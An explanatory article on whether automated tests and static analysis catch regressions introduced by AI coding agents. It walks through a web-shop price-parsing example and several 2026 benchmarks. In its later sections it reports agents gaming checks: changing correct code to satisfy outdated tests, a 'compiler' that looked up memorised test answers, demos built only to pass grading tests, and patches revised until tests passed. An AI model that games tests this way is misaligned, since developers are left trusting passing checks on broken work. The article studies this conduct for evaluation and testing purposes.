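# Can Automated Tests and Static Analysis Catch Regressions in Code Written by AI Agents?

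## Regressions, test suites and static analysis explained

A regression is a fault that arises when a change to a program breaks something that used to work. For example, someone adds gift wrapping to a web shop, and the shop starts charging the wrong postage to Ireland, although nobody meant to change postage. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2018) from ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, defines regression more broadly as any loss of quality that a change causes, so a program that still gives right answers but gives them more slowly would qualify. Studies of coding agents mostly use the first, narrower definition.

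Changes to programs have always caused regressions, but in the past few years coding agents have begun to make these changes. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a project by itself until it reports the task done. Well-known examples are Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. A developer types a request in plain English and comes back later to a finished change. Willison explains in *What is agentic engineering?* that ordinary software sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model requests, returns the result, and repeats this until the model has reached the goal. One of the tools executes code, so the agent can try out its work as it goes.

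That change may also have damaged something else. To find out, developers rely on two kinds of automated check: tests, which run the program, and static analysis, which examines its code without running it.

### Tests, assertions and oracles

An automated test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the output with the expected output. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of a handbook by Google engineers, gives a minimal example that creates a calculator, subtracts 5 from 2, and checks that the answer equals −3. That check is an assertion, a statement that must be true at that point in the run. The test fails if the assertion is false or if the program crashes. Otherwise it passes, so a test with no assertions passes whenever the program gets to the end without crashing.

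The −3 comes from arithmetic, but the right output of most programs can't be looked up in a textbook, so somebody or something has to decide it. Testers call this the oracle. It can be a number that a programmer typed into an assertion, a written specification, or an older version of the same program whose answers people trust. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the oracle from the source of the inputs. A language model may invent the inputs while a reference program supplies the expected outputs. The distinction matters because if the model supplies both, its expected outputs may be wrong.

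Over the years a project collects hundreds or thousands of such tests, called its test suite, and runs them as the code changes. Bender recounts that around 2005, more than 80% of the releases of Google's web server at one point contained bugs that affected users and that engineers had to roll back. The technical lead then required tests with every new change, and within a year the number of emergency releases fell by half. There was no control group, but the way tests catch regressions is clear. A test written for an old feature can still be run after later changes, and if it passed before a change and fails afterward, that change is the first thing to check.

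Researchers call a test pass-to-pass if it passed before a change and should still pass after it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a study of coding agents on long runs of requests, uses the same idea to define a regression as a test that passed before the agent handed in its work and fails afterwards. This definition lets researchers count regressions, but it leaves out broken behaviour that no test checks.

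### A function that reads prices

Suppose a web shop imports its stock list from suppliers' files. Each row holds a price in the form of text, and a function (a named, reusable piece of code) turns the text into a number. Here it is in Python:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    if text == "":
        return None
    return float(text)
```

`None` is Python's way of writing "no value". Some suppliers leave the price blank, and for a blank the function returns `None` instead of a number. The code that calls the function depends on this:

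```python
def import_row(row):
    price = parse_price(row["price"])
    if price is None:
        hold_for_review(row)
    else:
        publish(row, price)
```

A row without a price waits until a person has looked at it. Every other row goes on sale.

Now one supplier starts to write prices with a dollar sign, and `float`, the built-in function that converts text into a number, stops with an error on "$4.50". A developer asks a coding agent to make `parse_price` accept a leading currency sign. The agent delivers this:

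```python
def parse_price(text):
    text = text.removeprefix("$")
    if text == "":
        return 0.0
    return float(text)
```

The line with `removeprefix` does what the developer asked. But the agent also changed the function to return 0.0 instead of `None` when the price is blank. As a result, the price in `import_row` is never `None`, and a row with a blank price goes straight on sale at 0.0. The change looks like an improvement to anyone who sees only the function, because it now always returns a number.

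The project has a test suite for `parse_price`, with three tests in it:

```python
def test_whole_price():
    assert parse_price("12") == 12.0

def test_price_with_cents():
    assert parse_price("4.50") == 4.5

def test_empty_price():
    parse_price("")
```

All three tests pass both before and after the change. The first two cover ordinary prices, which the function still handles correctly. The third calls the function with an empty string. The function now returns 0.0 instead of `None`, but the test still passes because it contains no assertion.

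These tests run every line of the new function, so its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, is 100%. As Bender notes, executing a line is different from verifying that it worked. The empty test makes matters slightly worse, because without it a coverage report would have marked `return 0.0` as a line no test had reached, and somebody might have looked at it.

Language models do write such tests in practice. In *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026) had models write a test suite for a commercial web application. They found that close to 40% of the tests the models produced on their own added coverage but were ineffective.

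### From request to merge

The agent makes its change on a branch, a separate line of work in the project, so nothing it does reaches the shop yet. Checks begin at this stage. Willison, in *First run the tests*, starts each session on an existing project by telling the agent to run the test suite, because an agent that has worked out how to run the tests will almost certainly run them again after its edits. Some products run checks automatically, including Copilot, the coding agent from the code-hosting site GitHub. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), Copilot runs the project's tests and linter, along with several security and quality tools, and tries to fix any problems they find before it asks for review.

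A linter is the simplest form of static analysis. It parses the code and reports misspelt names, unused variables and similar mistakes. CodeQL, another tool on GitHub's list, searches code for patterns that tend to make programs insecure, and type checkers compare the kinds of value that functions pass to one another. An ordinary linter reports no error in the new `parse_price`, because the function is well-formed Python and 0.0 is a valid number. The rule that the shop should not charge 0.0 is specific to the shop, so the linter doesn't check for it.

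When the agent has finished, it opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Each pull request has its own page, where people can see the changed lines, discuss them and see the results of the checks.

At this point continuous integration normally takes over. The name comes from the practice of merging everyone's work often, but it usually means a service that runs a project's checks each time someone pushes a change. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) lists static analysis, test execution and build validation among these checks. Much of this repeats what the agent has already done, but the results no longer depend on the agent's own report, and everyone on the project can see them. GitHub does not start these automated workflows by default for pull requests from its own agent, so a person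 has to start them. For `parse_price`, the page shows three passing tests and a clean report from the linter.

A human then reviews the code. Bender says one benefit of tests is that reviewers can check that each case has a passing test instead of working through every case in their heads. Although sensible, this advice would mislead the reviewer here, who wonders about blank prices, sees that `test_empty_price` passes, and moves on.

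A project can require approval and passing checks before a pull request is merged. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that the merge button stays disabled until the pull request meets every requirement. These requirements seem to stop a good deal of agent work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined more than 33,000 pull requests by five coding agents and found that the unmerged ones frequently failed the project's automated checks. But that finding concerns changes with visible failures, and the `parse_price` change has none. The reviewer approves it, and it is merged.

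Testing continues after a change is merged. *Continuous Integration*, Tannenbaum's chapter of the Google handbook, explains that most teams at Google run only fast, reliable tests before merging a change and leave slower, larger ones for afterwards. Running every test first would keep engineers waiting too long, and it would still miss some failures, because two changes to completely different files can each pass alone but break a test together. The team later builds and tests a release candidate, a version of the whole program that might go to users, and may deploy it to a small percentage of production before the rest. Bugs become much more disruptive the later they are caught, because an engineer unfamiliar with the change must work out what went wrong, its author must remember it, and other people are already affected.

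None of the later stages is sure to catch the web shop's error, because the site doesn't crash and still takes orders and sends confirmations. Unless one of the larger tests imports a row with a blank price, the first person to notice will be an undercharged customer. The change is then an escaped regression, one that passes every check and reaches users or later work.

ISTQB's defect detection percentage measures the share of defects that a check catches. It is the number of defects the check found, divided by that number plus the defects found later by any other means. If the checks before a merge stop eight regressions and customers report two more, the percentage is 80%. A regression that nobody notices isn't counted, so the true percentage may well be lower.

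### What a request leaves out

The new feature would have been easy to check because the request supplies the test, which is to give the function "$4.50" and expect 4.5. Behaviour preservation is the requirement that a change leave alone all behaviour its author was not supposed to alter. This is harder to test because the request does not list that behaviour. It does not cover blank prices, minus signs, stray spaces, or the monthly sales report that perhaps calls the same function. A developer who tried to list everything that should stay the same would end up describing most of the program.

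This difficulty is much older than language models. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, took the name "frame problem" from artificial intelligence, where a description of an action has to state what the action changes and that everything else stays the same. Formal specifications of procedures have the same problem. People naturally write down the effect they want, but listing all the effects they don't want is long-winded.

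Adding "and change nothing else" to the request may help, but nobody can check that instruction without knowing what "else" covers. Taken literally, it isn't even what the developer wants, since the point of the request was to change what happens on "$4.50", which used to cause an error. The developer also didn't specify what should happen when a price field holds a dollar sign and no digits. The old function stopped with an error in that case, and the new one returns 0.0, but neither seems right for a shop.

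The evidence of what people rely on is therefore in the project, in the code that calls the function, the record of past changes, and above all the tests. An agent can search there and still draw the wrong conclusion. Cuadron and Gupta trace a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had to make some decorators (wrappers that add behaviour to a function) stackable. It searched the history for older behaviour to keep and found that the decorators were new. It had added them itself for an earlier request, which it no longer remembered. It concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned them, and two tests from the earlier request then failed. Such breakage happens in other runs too. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that 11.4% of requirements that had already worked failed at a later check.

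The decorators had tests that exposed the damage, although the agent could not see them. In the web shop, however, the rule that a blank price must give `None` is reflected only in a condition in `import_row`, which none of the three tests runs. Liang and colleagues note that passing tests alone do not establish that two programs behave alike.

What share of the regressions that coding agents introduce can tests and static analysis catch before they reach users or later work? And are agents, like human programmers, likely to keep making some mistakes that imperfect checks will miss?

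## How often coding agents break existing behaviour

Most benchmarks for coding agents count regressions using changes that a project's developers made in the past. Researchers restore the code to its state just before a change, describe the change in words, and ask an agent to make it. They then run two groups of tests on the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' change, so they show whether the agent did the job. Pass-to-pass tests show whether the agent broke anything that already worked. Researchers usually hide at least the new tests from the agent so that it cannot fit its code to them.

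Such a count misses breakage that no test checks, as in the web shop. These benchmarks also start every task from code people wrote, whereas an agent that works on a project for weeks builds mostly on its own earlier work. Some newer benchmarks therefore use chains, in which each task starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. The grader reruns the tests of the earlier tasks at every step, so it can also detect when an agent breaks a feature it added itself.

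### Twenty requests in a row

The most detailed measurement of this kind is BOBA-Bench, which Cuadron and Gupta released in November 2026. They searched the histories of 140 open-source Python projects for stretches of work that changed both tests and program code, and kept only those whose new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it. They arranged these changes into chains of 20, in historical order, with each change serving as one request. The 280 chains contain 5,600 requests, of which 4,404 are distinct because some chains overlap. The developers' own solution to a typical request changed 73 lines.

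A language model wrote the specifications from the hidden tests and could have left out behaviour the tests require, which would make those tests impossible for any agent to pass. To guard against this, Cuadron and Gupta had models from three different families check every specification against its tests until all three accepted the same text. No human has yet reviewed the specifications. They also kept a chain only if the developers' own patches passed every hidden test at all 20 steps.

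The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation, together with the project as the previous request left it. It edits the code, runs whatever tests it can see, and submits. A separate grader then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. Cuadron and Gupta call it a silent miss when the new request's own tests fail, and a regression when a test that used to pass fails. The grader stops requiring an old behaviour once the developers themselves have changed it on purpose. The agent never sees the results, and the next request follows even if tests failed.

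Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. In the table below, a chain is complete if the project passes every hidden test after request 20, even if the agent broke something earlier and later fixed it. A chain is clean only if every request passed at its own step and no passing test ever broke. Cuadron and Gupta call this the strict measure. The regressions column shows chains in which a passing test broke at any point. All figures are percentages.

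| Model | Chains complete | Chains clean | Chains with a regression | Requests completed inside chains | Requests completed on developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 22.9 | 84.0 | 96.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 50.5 | 28.1 | 80.8 | 94.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 38.7 | 35.1 | 75.2 | 93.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 38.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 | 95.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 | 73.0 | 93.4 |
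| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 40.9 | 30.1 | 73.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50.3 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 74.2 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45.2 | 33.3 | 42.2 | 71.8 | 93.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 42.8 | 68.8 | 95.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 42.4 | 66.2 | 94.6 |

On average, the agents completed 51% of chains, but only 39% cleanly. Even the best model broke a passing test in nearly a quarter of its chains.

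The last two columns show that every model completed 93% to 97% of single requests when building on the developers' code, but only 66% to 84% inside chains. Part of this gap arises because the grader carries unmet requirements forward. If an agent misses something at request 5 and never repairs it, requests 6 to 20 also count as incomplete. New failures occurred at only 8.6% of requests. The samples also differ. Cuadron and Gupta measured results on the developers' code at points where the model had also built a fully passing version of its own, with retries, which probably leaves out some of the hardest stretches.

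The rest of the gap comes from the broken code itself. Cuadron and Gupta had each of three models retry requests that had followed one of its silent misses, this time starting from the developers' code. The models failed 6% to 14% of these requests when starting from the developers' code and 22% to 29% when starting from their own broken code, though the difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance.

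### How small failure rates add up

While a chain was still clean, the next request had a 3% to 6% chance of producing the first failure, depending on the model, and this chance did not decrease as the chain went on. If each request fails independently with probability *h*, the share of chains still clean after 20 requests is (1 − *h*)^20. This gives 54% for a failure rate of 3% and 29% for a rate of 6%, close to the 56% and 28% measured for the best and worst models. Cuadron and Gupta did the same calculation with each model's own rate and came within three percentage points of the first-attempt result for all ten models.

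An agent that gets 97 out of 100 requests right will fail at least once in nearly half of all 20-request projects. Halving its failure rate to 1.5% would leave 74% of projects without a failure. To keep 95% of projects free of failures, it could fail at only about one request in 400.

These rates include silent misses. Regressions made up 44% of the 1,645 first failures in the chains, so an agent working on intact code broke tested behaviour on roughly 2% of requests. At that rate, about 33% of 20-request chains would contain a regression, close to the 35% average across the ten models.

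The formula wrongly treats requests as independent. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if the positions had been unrelated. A team therefore can't rely on a second model to make its mistakes on different requests. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of the 280 chains and none of them completed another 44, so the smooth curve is an average over easy chains and nearly impossible ones.

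Agents rarely fix what they have broken or left undone. Of 12,401 tests that failed during a chain, only 27% passed at a later request, usually within one or two requests. This is why the share of complete chains is only 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the share of clean ones. Results improved when agents received a short external message that verification had failed.

### What went wrong in the failed requests

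Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 assign a cause to each of the 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts. GPT-5.6 was given the specification, the agent's change, the developers' change and the failing tests. It labelled 28% of the failures as regressions, the most common mistake by agents. It attributed another 14% to the agent leaving out part of the specification, 11% to incorrect logic, and 7% to code that the tested part of the program never reached.

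GPT-5.6 flagged 33% of failures as possibly the benchmark's fault, for example because a hidden test was stricter than the specification. A second model, Claude Fable 5.1, then reran those cases and the unlabelled ones, 1,733 in all. It confirmed faulty tests in 795 of them, about one in six of all failures, and attributed 743 to the agent.

No human checked these labels, and in an earlier trial two models chose the same label in only 55% of cases. The share of regressions is more reliable than the rest, because the test results alone give nearly the same figure, 29% of all failures. The faults in the benchmark are a bigger concern for the headline numbers. If one in six first failures were also spurious, a 6% failure rate would really be 5%, and 36% of chains would stay clean instead of 29%, so most would still fail at some point. Another model or another attempt passed 4,614 of the 4,787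 requests from a correct starting point, so few of them were impossible.

Of the first failures, 731 were regressions. In 624 of these, the agent broke a test for an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back, so it had damaged its own earlier work, as GPT-5.6 did with the decorators. Another 103 broke only the project's original tests, which the agent could have run.

Visible tests may prevent most regressions, but the comparison is not clean evidence of this, because the hidden tests cover the newest code, which is probably the most likely to change again. A side experiment does support the idea. When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests of earlier requests in the project for the agents to see, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the requests that came next. Some of that gain came from the names and conventions the tests revealed.

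Visible tests can also lead an agent to cause a regression. In a small library called lkml, request 2 was for a function that writes out a dictionary, with its name followed by a space and an opening brace. Two older tests in the project still required a colon after the name. The developers had updated those tests, but the benchmark hid the new versions. Request 4 was only for a separate function for lists. Claude Fable 5 wrote it, ran the test suite, and saw the two old tests fail. It confirmed that they had failed before its change and noted that the problem was outside its task, but it added the colon anyway. This made all 87 tests pass and broke the behaviour from requests 2 and 3.

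The outdated tests are an artefact of what the benchmark hides, but real projects have outdated tests too. An agent that aims for a fully passing test suite may change correct code to make outdated tests pass.

### Building on agent-written code

Agents might do worse in chains because their code is untidy and hard to extend even when it is correct, or because it contains mistakes that interfere with later work. The difference matters because tests can detect mistakes but not untidiness.

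*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' work on top of developers' earlier changes with their work on top of their own. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks of each sequence once from each starting point, with the same instruction and hidden tests. Five coding systems, each run with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

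Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code than on the developers' code. Chance does not explain this, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. When Pan and colleagues also required all earlier tests to pass, the gap widened to 14 points, with agents succeeding 33.6% of the time on the developers' code and 19.6% on their own.

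Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed the tests from earlier tasks. In 68% of pairs it failed some of them, and only 1.9% of those runs ended with every test passing. This is partly by definition, since an agent that solves the new task but leaves an old failure unfixed still counts as unsuccessful. But agents were also 7.6 percentage points less likely to solve the new task than when they started from the developers' code. In the other pairs, where the agent's code passed all earlier tests, this disadvantage disappeared. After leaving out tasks that the earlier work had already solved, they found agents 2.7 points more successful on their own code than on the developers', with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

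BOBA-Bench found much the same. Agent code that had passed all its hidden tests was nearly as good a base for the next request as the developers' code, with an average difference of one point. So the disadvantage of building on agent code seems to come mostly from failures that a thorough enough test suite could have exposed.

An inherited test failure isn't always a regression, though. In 28% of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the feature had never worked. The runs on the developers' code show regressions more clearly, because every earlier test passes at the start. Averaged over the ten combinations of system and model, agents solved about 46% of later tasks in those runs, but only about 34% without breaking an earlier test. This means they broke an earlier test in about a quarter of the tasks they solved.

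The regression rate in SWE-Maintain is far higher than the two regressions per hundred requests in BOBA-Bench. The benchmarks tested different models, and SWE-Maintain's instructions are also much shorter, with a median of 24 words compared with 493 for BOBA-Bench's specifications. A short request leaves more of the program's required behaviour unstated, and many real requests are probably closer to 24 words than to 493.

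*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents usually did worse when working on agent-written code than on human-written code, although other comparisons have favoured agent code. It used 1,377 tasks from existing benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. Its method, CodeThread, empties the functions that a benchmark task will change and has an agent rewrite them. The rewrite is kept only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests without already solving the benchmark task. The same agent then attempts that task twice, once with the rewritten functions and once with the human ones. Agents did worse with the rewritten functions in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. The average loss was about 8 points for refactoring tasks and 4 for bug fixes.

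Some of the disagreement may be due to the use of older models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5). The results are also quite noisy because each model attempted each case only once. In 36% of the 454 cases where the two starting points led to different outcomes, starting from the agent's code gave the better result.

Patel and colleagues also looked for what predicted failure on agent code, and found that common measures of complexity mostly did not. The clearest predictors were differences in how the rewritten functions validated input and handled errors, like the one that turned a blank price into 0.0. If those differences caused the failures, some of the rewritten functions were already wrong when the later task began, and the pass-to-pass tests did not cover the inputs that would have shown it. The results of the three studies are then easier to reconcile, because agent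 code that passes its tests is a good foundation to the extent that those tests are thorough.

In one such case, Pan and colleagues asked an agent to make parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules, work under Python 3. The developers had solved this by defining two missing names once for the whole file, while the agent repaired only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. But code from later in the project's history relied on the two names. By the third task, 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version, with errors in code unrelated to the request.

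### The earlier picture, and larger projects

Regressions looked considerably more common in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) than in BOBA-Bench eight months later. *SWE-CI* tested 20 models from eight providers on 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. In each task, agents bring an old version of a project up to a newer one, which is on average 233 days and 71 saved changes later. An architect agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, which a programmer agent then implements. The two repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

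Chen and colleagues report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test broke in any round. Most models scored below 0.25, which means they broke at least one passing test in more than three quarters of tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, scored above 0.5. A popular Engineer's Codex summary, *Most Coding Agents Break 75%+ of Their Own Fixes Over Time*, misstates this result in its title. The rate measures tasks, not fixes, and a single broken test in 20 rounds is enough to count against a task. The summary also gives the number of models as 18, while the current paper has 20.

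Comparing these figures with BOBA-Bench, where 23% to 43% of chains had regressions, suggests fast progress, and some of it is surely real. Within BOBA-Bench, where the tasks are identical, the regression rate of Anthropic's Opus models fell from 42% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to 28% for Opus 5 in July and 23% for Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI's models improved less steadily. Their rate fell from 42% for GPT-5.6 to 35% for GPT-6 Astra, then rose to 38% for the later GPT-6.1.

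However, the two benchmarks differ too much to compare directly. Agents in SWE-CI keep returning to the tests that still fail, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this trial and error on hard problems makes later regressions more frequent. SWE-CI also uses projects with at least three years of active maintenance and more than 500 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. The median project in BOBA-Bench has 46 stars and about 420 lines of Python when its first chain begins. An agent can read all of a program that small before changing it, but not a company's million-line system, where far more code may also depend on the function it edits. A large system may also have a much better test suite, so its regression rate could be higher or lower. These benchmarks cover only Python, except for CodeThread, which compares success on later tasks instead of counting regressions.

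### Regressions that no test recorded

These counts include only regressions that broke a test, so Cuadron and Gupta expect the true share of regressions to be higher. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these studies, because the number of regressions that the hidden tests missed is unknown.

In 38.5% of first failures in BOBA-Bench, all the tests for the new request passed and only earlier behaviour broke. A team that ran only the new feature's tests would have accepted all of these changes, but it would have rejected them if it had also kept and run the tests for every earlier feature.

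## What a passing test suite shows

Even if a team keeps all its old tests and runs them on every change, a change that passes may still have broken something. How likely that is depends on what the tests can detect and how often the agent breaks things.

### From a fault to a failed test

Four things must happen before a test exposes a fault. Johnson-Matthews (2024), in *Model-driven Test Design*, lists them for students of software testing:

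1. The test runs the faulty code (reachability).
2. The program's state goes wrong, meaning that some value differs from what it should be (infection).
3. The wrong value spreads to an output or to the program's final state (propagation).
4. An assertion checks a part of the output that is wrong (revealability).

Older versions of this model ended with propagation. According to *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018), the textbook authors Ammann and Offutt added the last condition because most of a program's final state can be wrong while the oracle checks only the parts that are still correct.

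In the web shop, `test_empty_price` meets the first three conditions. It runs the line `return 0.0`, the value there should be `None`, and the function returns the wrong value directly to the test. The test lacks only the assertion `assert parse_price("") is None`, which would have failed on the agent's version. The other two tests never run the faulty line.

Tests can miss faults at the other steps too. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, give examples from a small Java class that stores a set of items. They make one function at a time return a fixed value and rerun the tests. When the function that compares two sets always returns "equal", the state never goes wrong and the tests pass, because they compare only two empty sets, for which "equal" is correct.

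When the function that checks whether a set is empty always returns true, it produces a wrong value during the test, but the error doesn't affect the final result. The test looks for items shared by two sets, one containing 1 and the other containing 2. The program treats the sets as empty and returns no shared items, which is correct. A tester can fix the comparison test by adding two sets that differ, whereas `test_empty_price` already has the right input and needs only an assertion.

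### Coverage

Coverage measures only whether the tests run the code. It is popular because nobody can test every input. Johnson-Matthews gives the example of a function that averages three whole numbers, each with over 4 billion possible values, which makes nearly 80 octillion combinations. A rule such as "run every line at least once" gives testers a manageable goal and a point at which to stop.

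Low coverage is a useful warning, since tests can't detect a fault in a line they never run, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that they would catch one. Vera-Pérez and colleagues deleted the bodies of functions that the tests ran in 15 Java projects, substituting a fixed return value where one was needed, and collected 312 cases in which every test still passed. In 63% of these cases, the tests triggered an error in the program's state, but either the error never reached the test or no assertion checked it. Because the researchers selected cases that the tests had missed, these figures don't show how common such functions are.

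### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the later steps as well. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small artificial fault, and runs the test suite on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

Suppose the web shop's team had tried this on the original `parse_price`, before the agent touched it. Six mutants are enough to show how it works:

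| Change to the original function | Result |
|---|---|
| `text == ""` becomes `text != ""` | All three tests fail |
| `text == ""` becomes `False` | `test_empty_price` fails, because `float("")` causes an error |
| `return float(text)` becomes `return None` | Both tests of ordinary prices fail |
| `return float(text)` becomes `return round(float(text))` | `test_price_with_cents` fails |
| `return None` becomes `return 0.0` | All tests pass |
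| `text == ""` becomes `text <= ""` | All tests pass |

The tests detect four of the six mutants. No test could detect the last one. Python compares strings alphabetically, and nothing comes before the empty string, so `text <= ""` is true for exactly the same strings as `text == ""`. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score, which is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

The remaining undetected mutant, `return 0.0`, is the mistake the agent later made. Mutation testing would have shown the team that no test checked the result for a blank price. Adding the missing assertion raises the mutation score to 100%, though coverage was already 100% without it.

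An 80% score does not mean that the tests catch 80% of real regressions. Adding five more easily detected mutants of the line `return float(text)` would raise the score to 90% without improving the tests. Equivalent mutants add more uncertainty, because no program can decide in every case whether two pieces of code behave alike. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had three language models vote on each mutant. They also used the equivalent mutants to find tests that are too strict, since a test should not reject a mutant that behaves correctly.

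Their study also provides evidence that mutants resemble the mistakes agents make. Yu and colleagues took patches (proposed code changes) that leading agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They then had GPT-5 write more tests in stages. The first batch exposed at least one wrong patch in each of 190 tasks. Tests aimed at lines that no test had run yet exposed wrong patches in 8 more tasks, and tests aimed at undetected mutants did so in another 53, bringing the total to 251. However, a language model had written these mutants as plausible wrong solutions, so the result is weaker evidence that simple swaps like those in the table resemble agents' mistakes.

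### How likely a passing change is to be broken

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 changes and 5% of them, or 100, contain a regression. A test suite with a detection rate of 75% catches 75 of these and misses 25. If the suite raises no false alarms, the other 1,900 changes also pass. So 25 of the 1,925 passing changes, or 1.3%, contain a regression.

In general, let *r* be the regression rate and *d* the detection rate. A share *r*(1 − *d*) of all changes is broken and passes anyway, and a share 1 − *r* is sound and passes. The chance that a passing change is broken is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

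*r*(1 − *d*) / (*r*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *r*) = *r*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *rd*)

If 20% of the agent's changes contain a regression, the same tests leave a 5.9% chance that a passing change contains one. A pass therefore gives less assurance when the change comes from a less reliable agent. To bring the risk back down to 1.3%, the team would need tests that catch about 95% of regressions.

Measured regression rates vary even more than this. Agents broke tested behaviour on about 2% of requests in BOBA-Bench, but in about a quarter of the later tasks they solved in SWE-Maintain. If a test suite caught 75% of regressions, 0.5% of the changes that passed would still contain one at the lower rate, and 7.7% at the higher rate.

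### Editing until the tests pass

The formula assumes that the tests are first run on a finished change, but a coding agent has usually already run the visible tests and edited its code until they passed.

Of the 2,000 changes in the earlier example, 100 are broken at first. If the agent properly repairs the 75 regressions that the tests expose and breaks nothing else, 25 broken changes remain, or 1.25%. If it only makes the failing tests pass without repairing the underlying faults, all 100 remain, or 5%. In both cases all 2,000 changes now pass, so running the same tests again in continuous integration detects none of the remaining faults.

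Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured what happens when a model can edit its code or the test after a failure. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 449 tasks, with tests the same model had generated from the task descriptions. In 229 tasks the first patch passed the generated test, but 50 of these patches (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. In the other 220 tasks, the model could revise its code or the test up to 15 times. It produced a passing patch in 22 of them, and 14 of those patches (64%) failed the hidden tests. The 220 tasks were presumably harder, so the editing may not explain the whole difference.

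One of the tasks involved how the web framework Django displays JSON, a text format for data. The generated test checked one simple value, which the revised patch displayed correctly. For a value that JSON can't represent, the patch showed an empty placeholder, but the hidden test required the value itself.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried telling the model only whether the test had passed, without showing it the test. Even then, 8 of the 14 revised patches that passed were wrong. In a last experiment, they showed the model the benchmark's real tests for the new behaviour. Of the 223 patches that passed these, 13 (5.8%) failed older tests in the project. With GPT-4o, 22 of 194 (11.3%) did. Both models are now old, and current agents probably do better.

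Newer models show the same pattern on larger programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small JSON reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. The hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. For example, the visible tests for a database checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test did both in one query.

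Every model passed nearly all of the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, especially the weaker models. The gap grew with program size, from at most 21 percentage points in programs under 10,000 lines to 100 in some programs over 25,000 lines, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", but some of it came from honest attempts whose parts failed to work together. At least one case was plainly a cheat, a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs.

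Agents can also pass tests without delivering what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the grading tests put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the requested library unused or missing.

Choosing relevant tests helps only to a degree. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test run in each of 893 attempts by Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. In about half of the attempts, the model had run the test file or module that the hidden tests belonged to, but 28% of those patches still failed the hidden tests. When the model had run other tests from the project, 40% failed.

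### Passing patches that were wrong

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed et al., 2026) compared test results with human judgement. Three models attempted 212 small changes taken from the histories of eight C projects, 187 of them bug fixes. Each model received the file and the developers' description of the change, and answered once without running anything. The models were GPT-4o and two smaller ones, so the study is a poor guide to current agents, but it is more useful as a check on the projects' test suites.

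Chong and colleagues were able to run a project's test suite on 143 of GPT-4o's patches, and 124 passed. Two doctoral students then examined every patch by hand, tracing what it did with the inputs that had caused the bug. In the seven projects that had test suites, they judged only 60 of GPT-4o's patches correct. Even if all 60 were among the 124 that passed, the other 64, more than half, were wrong. The mismatch was worst in FFmpeg, a large audio and video library, where all 56 testable patches passed but only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 patches were correct.

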